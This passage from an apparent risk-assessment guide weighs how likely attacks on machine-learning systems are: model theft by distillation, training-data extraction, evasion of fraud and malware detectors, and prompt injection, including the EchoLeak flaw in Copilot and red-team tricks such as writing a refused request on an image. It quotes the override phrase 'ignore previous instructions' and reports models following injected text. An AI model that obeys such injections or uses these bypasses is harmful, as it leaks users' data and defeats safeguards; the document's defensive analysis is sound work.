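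A small model is more exposed, because an attacker can afford to train similar ones. *Warning Signs* (Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong and colleagues, 2019) describes two early experiments on models far smaller than today's chatbots. In one, researchers who had only a person's name and access to a facial recognition system reconstructed a recognisable image of that person's face. They used the confidence score that the system returned with each answer to judge whether each change to the image brought it closer. In the other, researchers predicted individual patients' genetic markers from a model that recommended doses of a medicine.

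Membership inference is useful only to someone who already holds a record and wants to learn whether a model was trained on it. That limits its appeal to criminals, but it suits a person who suspects that a company trained on their messages. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues mention a tool that Cornell researchers built to help the public check whether a model had used their data. A company may therefore be more likely to face a legal complaint backed by membership inference than a fraud that relies on it.

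All of these results come from researchers. None of the eight cases that Raff and colleagues examined is a malicious extraction of personal records through a model's answers. The closest is a facial recognition company that misconfigured a web service and left its training data and code open to anyone. An intruder would have had no reason to query the model, since the photographs themselves were available. Criminals who want personal records can generally break into a database or buy stolen ones, and either gives them complete files instead of fragments. Still, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. A few hundred dollars of queries look like ordinary use, and a company that doesn't keep or review its logs would probably never notice the attack.

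Personal data makes a leak more expensive, but it is much less certain to make one more likely. A company that exposes personal records may have to notify the people affected, pay fines and win back customers, whoever obtained the records and for whatever reason. Even a researcher who publishes one extracted medical file can cause much of that cost. The higher cost of a leak can decide whether protection pays for itself even when q stays the same. In the earlier example of differential privacy, protection costing $25,000 a year broke even at a yearly probability of 2.5%, because a leak would cost $2 million. If the records were anonymous sales figures and a leak cost $200,000, the probability would have to reach 25%, and if a leak cost $20,000, the protection could never pay for itself.

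### Proprietary value

A model has proprietary value if a competitor would pay for what it can do. That value may come from data nobody else has, such as an insurer's twenty years of claims, or from expensive training. The likely thief is a competitor, who can copy the model's abilities without seeing the training data.

Raff and colleagues doubt that many competitors would steal a model, because stealing one takes time and money, the copy is at best as good as the original, and the thief always lags behind the victim. Anyone capable of the theft could build a model instead, without the risk of a lawsuit. They point to OpenAI's GPT language model, which Microsoft licensed for $1 billion. Open-source developers reproduced much of its ability and gave the result away about a year later. Raff and colleagues think theft makes sense only if it takes obviously less effort than building the same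 product honestly.

Their main example, the copied translation service, assumes that the thief wants every pair of its languages and copies each one separately. A firm that sells only German–English translation would need just one pair. A thief that wants all the languages could copy about a hundred pairs and translate through English, with some loss of quality.

Their other case dates from 2011, when Google presented evidence that Microsoft's Bing was copying its search results by tracking queries in people's browsers and browser extensions. Google had planted false results to see whether they would appear on Bing. Microsoft denied copying in the way Google described, and Google took no legal action. Raff and colleagues conclude that Google needed no remedy, since its dominance of the market hardly changed. That is a reason to expect a small loss from theft, at least for a market leader,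 but a poor reason to expect theft to be rare. If Google was right, a rich competitor that could build its own search engine copied anyway, because copying improved its own.

The developers of the largest language models now describe the same behaviour on a much bigger scale. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said in February 2026 that others had tried to distil their models. Google cited an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

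The most detailed company account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), in which the company accuses three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers with large networks of false accounts. The resellers replaced banned accounts with new ones, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

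The requests show which abilities the laboratories wanted. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind answers it had already given, which produced worked examples for training another model. They also asked it to grade answers against a rubric, and those grades could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Moonshot and MiniMax focused on coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

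In June, Anthropic told two US senators about a larger campaign, in which it said people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million conversations with Claude through about 25,000 false accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). That is about 26 conversations per account per day, roughly what a busy legitimate customer might have. A limit on each account's usage would therefore catch little of this, and a company would have to notice that thousands of accounts were behaving alike.

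US agencies have since backed the accusations. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies say these companies have taken billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They also dispute DeepSeek's claim that one of its models cost $5.6 million to train, because the figure leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

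The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic supports controls on exporting advanced chips to China and presents its findings as an argument for them. It based its attributions on network addresses, payment details and other records that outsiders cannot inspect, although it says that industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. The agencies say the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence of state direction. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Even so, the accusations agree closely on method and scale, so a good deal of copying probably took place.

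How much the copying helped is much less certain. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but admitted that the company could not measure them precisely. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. If the models only appear to match, that would fit the view of Raff and colleagues that a copy stays inferior.

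But these laboratories were already building models, so that choice between stealing a model and building one doesn't describe what they did. They used Claude's answers as training material for the parts that are hardest to produce. Even an inferior result is worth having if it saves enough money. At five cents per exchange, an invented but plausible figure, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have cost about $650,000 and DeepSeek's 150,000 only $7,500. SecureWorld reports that the resellers charge a fraction of the official price, so the true cost could be lower. Producing the same material by hand would mean paying skilled programmers to write solutions to millions of tasks.

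Raff and colleagues count the risk of a lawsuit among the thief's costs, but that risk deters a foreign company hiding behind false accounts much less than it deters a domestic rival. A thief that can switch to the victim's newest model in a day does not fall far behind.

Most companies are much less attractive targets than Anthropic. The agencies name only a handful of victims, all developers of some of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic says that distillation at this scale requires advanced chips, so the thieves are companies that can already train large models. A regional insurer's claims model has few potential thieves, and most of them lack the staff to use a copy. The evidence from 2026 contradicts the claim that theft is unrealistic in general, but it does not mean that q is high for the average company.

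An insurer should still consider how much a rival would save by copying its model. Suppose the insurer's adjusters have assessed 200,000 claims at $10 each, so the labels in its training data cost $2 million. A competitor could submit its own unassessed claims to the model and train on the decisions for a few cents per claim. This would be far cheaper than building a model independently, provided the competitor had access to the insurer's model, its own stock of suitable claims and a market in which the insurer's judgements are useful.

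The large developers have defended their models mainly by controlling who can extract what. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimates from early evidence that new measures have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%. The measures mainly protect Claude's reasoning, which distillers value more than its final answers. Anthropic restricts how reasoning data moves between accounts, screens requests with a two-stage classifier and bans or charges persistent offenders. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts and puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

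Anthropic estimated the reduction itself, and its count would miss any distillers it failed to detect. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company also turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, because the thieves had been paying for access. These measures lower the success rate of theft but do not necessarily make attempts rarer. A company that bases its value of q in the break-even rule on successful thefts at well-defended developers will therefore set it too low for an undefended model.

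### Public data

Raff and colleagues' own GPT example is evidence against the claim that nobody would steal a model trained only on public, non-personal data. OpenAI trained the model largely on text from the public web, and Microsoft still paid $1 billion to license it. Collecting the text was a small part of the work, and OpenAI had also paid for the computing and the expertise to make training succeed.

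Tuning also adds value to a model that cannot be judged from the origin of its training data. The laboratories that copied Claude wanted its coding, reasoning and tool use, which a developer strengthens after the model has learned from web text. Klein told Fox News that reinforcement learning is increasingly critical to staying ahead, and that rivals can extract the resulting abilities through distillation.

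Labels can be proprietary even when the examples are public. A company might download 100,000 freely available satellite photographs and pay surveyors $2 each to mark storm damage. A rival could pay $200,000 to label the same photographs, or spend far less getting similar labels by querying the finished model.

The cost of replacing a model is therefore a better guide to the likelihood of theft than the source of its data. Raff and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that an ordinary model costs between $40 and $100,000 to train. Near the bottom of that range, theft is pointless because a competitor can download the same data and repeat the work in an afternoon. A company that adapts a free image model to public photographs, without paying for special labels, can reasonably treat theft as very unlikely. Many models that businesses use are built this way, and the claim holds for them.

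The condition about personal information is harder to meet than it sounds, because the public web is full of names, addresses and phone numbers. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages. They generated 600,000 samples, selected 1,800 that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 were. Of these, 46 contained individuals' names in text other than news stories, and 32 contained contact details.

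Public personal data in a training set scarcely raises the probability of a malicious attack, because someone who wants a phone number from a public page can find it with a search engine. But it does affect the company's legal position. People keep their rights under EU data-protection law over information that is already public, and a model may keep repeating a detail after the person it concerns has had the original page taken down. A company that describes its training data as public should therefore check whether it contains personal data.

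### Likelihood in EU data-protection law

EU regulators have their own test of likelihood for any model trained on personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not cover anonymous information, so it does not apply to a model that counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, set out the test in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request.

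The board asks authorities to judge individually whether each model is anonymous, and rejects the idea that storing parameters instead of records is enough. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it, including by probabilistic methods, is insignificant. The likelihood that somebody could obtain such data by querying the model, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means that the organisation or another person is reasonably likely to use.

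This test considers how easily the training data could identify someone. A file that contains one patient with a rare disease is riskier than a file of thousands of similar patients, because the rare record stands out. Authorities also look at how the developer selected and cleaned the data, whether training included a protection such as differential privacy, and how the model performed against known attacks, such as membership inference, model inversion and attempts to make it repeat its training data.

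The likelihood that someone could be identified depends partly on who might try and what means they have. The board contrasts a public model, which an unknown number of people can attack with an unknown range of methods, with an internal model that only employees can reach. An authority may expect different levels of testing and resistance to attack in the two cases. The board also considers the cost and time an attempt would take, the technology available, and any other information that would help to identify a person. An organisation has to document all this, because an authority that cannot confirm the claim of anonymity from the documents may conclude that the organisation has failed in its accountability duty.

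This likelihood differs from q because an estimate of q includes motive, so a company may rate an attack as improbable because criminals have easier targets. The board's test depends mainly on what people could reasonably do, and it also covers accidental disclosure. A model can fail the test without being attacked, for example if a chatbot gives a customer another customer's address in reply to an innocent question. A model can also fail when the expected loss is low. Under the break-even rule, a company might rationally accept a 1% yearly chance of a leak, but the board asks for an insignificant likelihood and gives no percentage. A model that fails remains subject to the GDPR, so the organisation needs a lawful basis for using it and may have to answer requests from the people whose data it contains.

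### Placing a model as low, medium or high

The likelihood of theft and the likelihood of training-data extraction need separate ratings, because the same model can attract competitors without holding a single private record. Four questions are enough for a first estimate:

1. Would a competitor who trained on the model's answers save much more than the queries cost?
2. Does a competitor exist that has the staff, the computing and the access to do it?
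3. Does the training data contain private records that someone could not get more easily elsewhere?
4. Are some of those records rare or frequently repeated, or does the model return long text or confidence scores that would help to reveal them?

The first two questions concern theft and the other two concern extraction.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Rebuilding costs about as much as copying, or no competitor could use a copy | A capable competitor would save a lot, but nobody is known to copy models of this kind | Competitors already copy comparable models |
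| Training-data extraction | No private records, or an easier source exists for all of them | The model holds private records that exist nowhere else, with no sign that it repeats them | The model holds such records, and tests or users have already made it repeat some |

The likelihood of theft is high for a leading commercial language model. For the insurer's claims model, it is medium if a rival has access to the model and low if none does. A hospital's scan classifier, trained on its own patients, probably has a low likelihood of theft, and a medium likelihood of extraction if an intruder could not get the scans more easily elsewhere. Both likelihoods are low for a product classifier that a shop has built from a free model and public photographs, provided the photographs show no identifiable people.

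## Judging likelihood from who can reach the model: customers, staff and outside content

How likely evasion and prompt injection are depends mostly on who can give the model input, whereas theft and data extraction depend on what the model holds. Raff and colleagues separate customer-facing models from internal ones and expect attackers to leave the internal ones mostly alone. That is a sensible first guess, but a model's users often aren't the people who write what it reads.

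### Why access makes evasion more likely

Evasion suits an outsider who can submit inputs, see the results, retry easily and gain from an error. Suppose a doctored payment has a 5% chance of getting past a bank's fraud model. A single attempt will probably fail, but a fraudster who can make 50 independent attempts at the same odds has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

An attacker who can see the results has better odds, because they can keep the changes that helped. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) outlines how this could work against a malware detector. The attacker makes random changes to a malicious file, keeps the version that comes closest to passing, and starts again from there. They don't need to know how the detector works. Someone who has installed an antivirus product at home can repeat this for hours without the maker noticing.

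Whether an attacker can profit from repeated attempts depends on the cost of each one. A fraudster who gains $100 from a success and spends $1 per attempt makes an average of $4 per attempt at a 5% success rate. If the bank blocks the card after every refusal, and having to buy new stolen cards raises the cost to $10 per attempt, the same fraudster loses an average of $5 per attempt, even though the model and its accuracy haven't changed.

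Even a completely public model can have an attack rate near zero if people have no motive to attack it. For example, anyone can point a museum's app at a painting, but a visitor gains nothing by tricking it into naming the wrong artist.

### Fraud, spam, phishing and malware

In these four fields, some of the people supplying the inputs make money from the model's mistakes. Google's Chrome browser, which uses machine learning to detect phishing pages, showed more than 3.5 million warnings a week in July 2022, according to Miao (2023). That count excludes the pages it missed. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing messages that staff at five companies reported over ten months. Every message had got past all the companies' security layers before its recipient recognised it.

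Such counts cannot be used directly as the attack rate p in the break-even rule, because p should include only inputs that somebody has altered to get past the model. An undisguised phishing page is an ordinary input for a phishing detector trained on thousands of similar pages, and missing it is an ordinary error.

The cases that Raff and colleagues collected show how much the methods vary. The antivirus maker Cylance had given its detector a list of trusted software to avoid false alarms. Whoever found the weakness took the product apart, recovered the list, and added text from it to malicious files, which the detector then passed as harmless. This "good strings" attack targeted a machine-learning model but used no machine learning. Researchers had described a similar trick in 2005, when they showed that adding innocent words to an email could get it past a spam filter.

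The attack on the spam filter of the security company Proofpoint did use machine learning. The filter left traces of its scoring in the emails it handled, and the attackers used these traces to train a copy of it. They then found emails that fooled the copy and sent them to the real filter. The attack did not affect other parts of Proofpoint's detection system, so Raff and colleagues consider the risk low. In both cases, outsiders reported the flaw to the company, and criminals may never have used it.

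The fraud against the Chinese tax office, in which criminals took $77 million, falls between the two. The criminals used deepfake software, which relies on machine learning, to impersonate real people, and the facial recognition system accepted faces that looked right. Adversarial training against tiny changes in an image would probably not have stopped them. This is the only one of the three cases with a known financial loss, and the criminals did not try to exploit a quirk in the model's mathematics.

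### How real attackers work

Most laboratory attacks use gradients, which measure how the model's output responds to a small change in each part of the input. Computing them exactly requires the model's parameters. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from gradients or the adversarial examples researchers study.

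The 100 altered phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues describe come from the same research. In July 2022 alone, a security company's working detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages (Vassilev and colleagues give 4,600), and the vast majority were simply unlike anything in its training data. The attackers behind the 100 pages used tricks that security specialists have known for decades. Because these pages are a selection, they show how attackers work but not how often attackers try.

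In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit. The team in third place needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Much of what an attack takes is therefore the attacker's time, which query counts don't measure. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 research papers on adversarial machine learning and found that only three gave a cost in dollars, and none of those three included human labour.

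The cost of preparing an attack includes the attacker's time. Samsinger and colleagues' game treats this cost as already paid. If each query costs a cent, 608 queries cost about $6, but two days of a skilled person's time could cost $1,000.

Real systems also have more than one layer of defence. Facebook's spam detection, which Apruzzese and colleagues examined, combines machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as sending thousands of test messages, and few events reach the deep-learning model in the last layer. The system also delays its response, so a spammer cannot easily tell which message triggered it. Anyone on Facebook can submit an input, but a spammer learns little from each attempt.

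In their slides, the researchers answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." An incident database contains only what someone noticed and reported, and a victim who spots a successful fraud may never find out how the attacker built the input.

Later work mostly agrees. Based on a survey of 271 practitioners, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* concludes that research often gives attackers information they would rarely have. But it also finds that all six attacks it considers could apply somewhere in practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) examines detectors that look for intruders in network traffic. Citing earlier work by Apruzzese, it says there is no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade one. It argues that blind changes, made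 without any knowledge of the detector, are the most practical attacks. The 2026 paper relies on the earlier research, so it isn't independent confirmation.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 80 operations in which Microsoft's red team, which attacks products before criminals do, tested over 100 AI products. Basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that accepted both text and images usually refused a harmful request typed as text, but often complied when the testers wrote the request on an image.

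Sophisticated attacks on models are rare, as Raff and colleagues argue, but a bank loses the same amount whether a fraudster used an optimisation algorithm or guessed well. In exposed fields, the attack rate is therefore higher than a count of sophisticated attacks suggests.

However, a robust model may do little against these cruder attacks, because a stretched logo or a new style of fraud may be nothing like the small changes used in adversarial training. In the lender example, the robust model broke even at 163 attacks a year because it cut their success rate from 100% to 8%. If it cut the success rate of fraudsters' real attacks by only 10 percentage points, it would break even only at nearly 1,500 attacks a year. A company should therefore test a robust model on attacks from its own records before buying it.

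### Hostile instructions on the open web

Prompt injection requires less skill than evasion, since the attacker only has to write a sentence. A customer-facing language model takes input from anyone who types into it, and often from web pages too. Its exposure to attack through web pages is easier to measure than its exposure through users.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for almost 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After checking the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about eight pages per million. Results from two search engines that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

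Few of these were attempts to steal anything. An injection could have more than one aim, so the categories below overlap.

| Aim of the injection | Number | Share of the 15,387 |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the system, mostly by making it output nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override the instructions, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
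| Promote a product, source, person or review | 1,521 | 10% |
| Extract secrets or the system's own instructions | 13 | 0.1% |

The most common template was a command for the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues classify this as offensive, but many of the people who used it probably just wanted to keep scrapers off their sites. In Common Crawl, site operators placed 81% of the injections on their own pages, and only 2% came from visitors, for example in forum comments. A company whose assistant reads the web will therefore probably encounter injections mostly from publishers who object to scraping.

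The researchers gave 13 models 100 pages in four formats, each page with a different injection, and asked for a summary. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the models received only the plain text of a page, because that format removes the signs that the instruction was invisible to human readers. Small models followed the injections most often, at 8% on plain text. Some of the apparent resistance came from long pages, which often exceeded what a model could process. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

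As a rough estimate from these figures, an assistant that summarised the plain text of a million random pages a year would process about eight that contain injections. At a success rate of 3.9%, it would follow an injected instruction about once every three years, and the result would usually be gibberish. Few companies would pay much to prevent that in a system that only summarises public pages.

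The estimate covers only the background level. The search relied on known English phrases, so it missed disguised wording and other languages. It also could not detect injections in pages behind a login, in pages that show them only to AI systems, or in emails and files sent to one company. Attackers who want something specific have good reason to use those routes, since an attack meant for a single target doesn't need to be published.

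Google's security researchers also searched Common Crawl, where so many articles discussed prompt injection that separating real attempts from harmless text became a major part of the work. Google (2026) left social media for a separate study, so its findings are also partial. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the researchers as saying that most attempts looked like experiments or pranks by individual website authors. Some pages contained instructions for the visitor's AI system to delete every file on the machine, which the researchers thought unlikely to work. The malicious category still grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

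An increase of a third in three months is fast, but it started from a very small base. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found similar repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of cases. Shared wording is weak evidence of organisation, though, because people also copy pranks from one another.

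None of these figures applies to people who type hostile messages directly into a company's chatbot. They need no hidden text, see every reply and can retry for free. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that handwritten prompts for getting round a model's safeguards circulate widely on online forums, so attackers don't need to write their own. Attackers' gains vary much more than the effort required. They might get an embarrassing screenshot from a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours, but could get money from one that can issue refunds. A company that already runs a chatbot can estimate the attack rate by reading a random sample of its conversations, which will tell it more than studies of web pages would.

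### Internal models that read outside material

The claim that internal models are safer is true of models whose inputs all come from the company itself. For example, a factory might use its own sensors to predict when a machine will need repair. An outsider would have to break into the factory's network to reach those readings, and an intruder there could do more serious damage than distorting the forecast.

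Many internal models process content written by outsiders. Only the security team sees a network intrusion detector's alerts, but the detector has to analyze traffic that intruders send. Recruiters may be the only users of a system that screens job applications, but applicants write every document it processes. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 injections, on 40 web pages, that tried to promote a job candidate. The number is small partly because most applicants send their CVs directly to employers, so those CVs don't appear in a web archive.

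An assistant that reads staff email is the clearest case of a model that outsiders can attack through the content it processes. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe one that summarises a user's messages. A scammer who has never had an account on the system sends an email with a hidden instruction to display a malicious link. The assistant puts the link in its summary, which the employee trusts.

In 2025 the security company Aim Security showed that this could happen in Microsoft 365 Copilot, one of the most widely used products of the kind. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails and files and giving the relevant passages to a language model. With a single crafted email, an attacker could have made Copilot gather private information and send it out of the company. Aim Security called the flaw EchoLeak. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*, the attack had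 to get past several protections, including Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions and a feature that removed suspicious links.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The attacker needed no account, and the victim did not have to click on anything. The entry also classes the attack as automatable, so one attacker could have tried it against many organisations.

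No evidence has emerged that anyone used the flaw. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that no one had exploited it in the wild. Microsoft fixed it without customers having to do anything. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded exploitation as "none" on 14 June 2025, three days after the flaw became public.

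No company is known to have been harmed by EchoLeak, a serious vulnerability that researchers found, so defenders of the internal/customer split could cite it as support. But Willison (2025) notes in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* that Aim Security had told Microsoft about it in January, so the product remained vulnerable for months after one outside team had found how to attack it. Microsoft runs the service and could look for signs of misuse. A company that builds its own assistant may keep no record of which emails the assistant read before each answer, and would then have no way of knowing whether it had been attacked.

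Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, had already seen the same kind of attack on about a dozen products. He attributes it to the combination of three features: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An assistant with all three is exposed even if every user is a trusted employee. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that outsiders may also be able to influence Google's workplace assistant through the data it reads, even if the user types nothing.

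In one operation, Microsoft's red team extracted private user data from a system that could run code, using prompts that were all written by hand. The testers first prompted the model in a language for which it had little training data to discover the names of the system's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that anyone who gives a language model untrusted input must assume that it can produce any output, including any private information in the input.

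That advice and the 1.6% success rate for injections on web pages seem hard to reconcile because they concern different attackers. The web pages carried generic text aimed at any system that read them, while the red team studied one product until an attack worked. A company estimating the success rate s0 against its own assistant should use a figure near 1.6% for stray web content and a much higher one for an attacker targeting the company. Such attackers appear to be rare, but one who succeeds may obtain the contents of the company's files.

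### Staff as attackers

Employees can also have a reason to fool a model. A sales manager might reword a customer's application until the credit model approves it, because the sale earns a commission. Staff know the business rules, see the results and can often retry, so they are better placed than most outsiders to do this.

Employees are deterred by what they would lose if caught. Suppose an employee gains $200 each time a false expense claim gets past a checking model. If each claim carries a 2% chance that the company finds out and dismisses the employee, and losing the job would cost the employee $50,000, the expected loss is $1,000 per claim. In the game, the penalty R₋ is therefore large for an employee, but close to zero for an anonymous scammer abroad. This deterrent disappears if the company never checks claims after the model approves them, or if a criminal takes over an employee's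 account and the employee takes the blame.

Raff and colleagues mention only one route for insiders, in which an attacker gets a job labelling training data and labels it wrongly. They expect this to be difficult when several people label each item. Employees can also bring in an outsider's text without bad intent, by pasting a supplier's document into a staff-only assistant or asking it to summarise a web page. Restricting who may log in does not prevent this.

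### Five questions about exposure

Dividing models into internal and customer-facing ones puts the intrusion detector and the factory's repair model in the same group. Five questions separate them better:

1. **Who can put content in?** Count everybody who writes anything that the model reads, including the senders of emails, the owners of web pages and the suppliers of files. If only trusted staff and the company's own equipment do so, evasion and injection are both unlikely.
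2. **Who sees the output?** An attacker who sees a decision or a score can improve the next attempt. An attacker who sees nothing has to guess, and can steal information only if the system has some way of sending it out.
3. **What is an error worth to them?** The answer may be money, a job interview, confidential files or nothing at all.
4. **What does a retry cost?** Besides fees and time, this includes the risk of discovery. Someone who wears a printed pattern on a hat to confuse a face-recognition camera, as in another of Raff and colleagues' cases, may draw a guard's attention on the first attempt.
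5. **What may the system do on its own?** A model that drafts a payment for a person to approve is less useful to a thief than one that sends the money. This question affects the likelihood of an attack, but even more its cost, c_a.

As a first estimate, the likelihood of attack is low if nobody who would gain from an error can supply content to the model. It is medium if such people can supply content but successful attacks on comparable systems are rare or have come only from researchers. It is high if criminals or other outsiders routinely attack comparable systems.

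| System | Who can put content in | Who sees the output | What an error is worth | Cost of a retry | What it does on its own | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card-payment fraud model | Anyone with a card number | The payer, at once | The price of the goods | A stolen card | Approves payments | High |
| Antivirus product on home computers | Anyone who writes a file | Anyone who installs it | Control of infected machines | Almost nothing | Lets files run | High |
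| Spam filter at an email provider | Anyone who sends email | The recipient, and a spammer with a test account | Sales or stolen passwords | Almost nothing | Delivers messages | High |
| Job-application screener | Any applicant | Recruiters; applicants learn only the result | An interview | Another application | Ranks candidates | Medium |
| Staff assistant that reads email and company files | Anyone who knows an address | Staff, and an attacker if data can leave | Confidential files | Another email | Searches files, loads links | Medium |
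| Factory repair forecast | The company's sensors | Engineers | Nothing to an outsider | Breaking into the network | Recommends a repair | Low |

Each rating applies to a system, so the same model can have different ratings in different systems. If a company used a language model to tidy up notes typed by staff, the likelihood of injection would be low. If it then connected the same model to the inbox where customers send complaints, the rating would rise to medium. Allowing the model to issue refunds from that inbox would add a reason to attack, even though the company had not retrained the model or opened it to new users.

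## Putting figures on likelihood and loss

To use the break-even rule, a company has to convert its rating of the likelihood of attack (low, medium or high) into a number, though a range is usually enough. If the whole range lies below the break-even rate, the ordinary model is cheaper whichever value is true. A better estimate is worth paying for only if the break-even rate falls inside the range.

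### From a rating to a range

Most people judge counts better than small percentages, so it helps to ask how many of 1,000 companies with a similar model would face theft or data extraction in a year. For evasion or prompt injection, the equivalent question is how many of 100,000 inputs would be attacks. Somebody who knows the system should give the lowest and highest figures they would defend. The table offers a starting point.

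| Rating | Companies in 1,000 that would face the attack in a year (q) | Attacks in 100,000 inputs (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Fewer than 2 | Fewer than 1 |
| Medium | 2 to 50 | 1 to 100 |
| High | More than 50 | 100 to 3,000 |

These ranges are rough assumptions, and they are wide because nobody has measured the rates properly. Two published figures fit the column for inputs. Khodayari and colleagues found hidden instructions on about eight web pages per million, or just under one in 100,000. Samsinger and colleagues suggest a realistic ceiling on attacks could be as low as 1% of inputs, or 1,000 in 100,000.

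The lender's robust model broke even at 163 fraudulent applications in 100,000. If the lender rates the likelihood as medium, it can keep its ordinary model, because the top of that range is 100. If it rates the likelihood as high, the range includes 163 and the lender needs its own figures. If each fraud cost a hundred times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even number would fall to about 33, and a medium rating would no longer be enough to decide either.

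### What practitioners have reported

Researchers began by asking companies what worried them. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developer in charge of models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. Only three of the 28 said they secured their machine-learning systems, 22 said they did not, and three government bodies gave no clear answer.

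Each organisation also named the attack that would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft and two chose adversarial examples. The question was about damage, not frequency, so the answers give no value for q. Kumar and colleagues suspect the publicity around the chatbot Tay explains the fear of poisoning. One security analyst called attacks on models futuristic and worried more about targeted phishing and malware.

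Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had experienced a circumvention of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers from their own contacts and online communities. One of these communities had formed around a toolkit for testing and defending models, so people interested in attacks were probably overrepresented.

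Twenty-four people, or 17.3%, said yes. Four of them described ordinary security problems, such as criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Six described data breaches, and nine wrote too little to classify. Only five, or 3.6% of the sample, described an attack on a model, and two of those, who worked on self-driving vehicles, doubted that anyone had caused the failure on purpose.

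In one of the remaining cases, job seekers tried to game a recruitment system. In another, workers at a partner company who felt threatened by automation stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Raff and colleagues had expected such sabotage to be difficult, at least where several people label each item.

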